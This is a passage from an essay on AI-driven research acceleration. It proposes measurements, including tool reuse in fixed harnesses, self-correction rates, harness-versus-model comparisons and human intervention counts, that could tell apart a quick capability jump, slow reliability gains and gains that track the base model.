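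Closing this gap could speed up research without making the acceleration self-sustaining. If better training made every model 50% more useful to researchers, progress would speed up once, but each further point of capability would still raise usefulness by the same percentage as before. For the acceleration to sustain itself, that percentage would have to grow, for instance because stronger models benefit more from good harnesses, as Argon seemed to.

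### Measurements that would favour each view

| Measurement | If a quick jump is coming | If reliability improves slowly | If gains follow the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of self-made tools by successive models in one fixed harness | Jumps after training aimed at tool use, even when general scores barely move | Creeps up, and stays lower late in long runs | Rises in step with general scores |
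| Share of its own wrong calls that an agent corrects | Rises sharply and holds up on longer tasks | Falls as tasks get longer | Rises with each new model, even without training aimed at it |
| An older model in its best harness against a newer one in a plain harness | The older model often keeps up | Both do badly on the longest tasks | The newer model wins easily |
| Human interventions on research tasks of a fixed length | Fall quickly at every length | Fall on short tasks long before long ones | Fall mainly when a new model arrives |

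The reuse rates would have to come with a count of the times a model could have reused a tool but didn't, since a model that saves fewer useless tools will have a higher reuse rate even if it is no better at using the tools it saves. Repeating the test in two or three harnesses would also help, because one harness may happen to suit one generation of models.

Some of the other measurements would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI's intervention figures would be more useful if the company reported them for the same kinds and lengths of task each time.

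Outsiders could measure reuse by running several generations of Gemini through the same game in Continual Harness, without changing the harness's code. If each day-long run cost about as much as Gemini Pro's did, ten runs of each of four models would cost only around $5,000.
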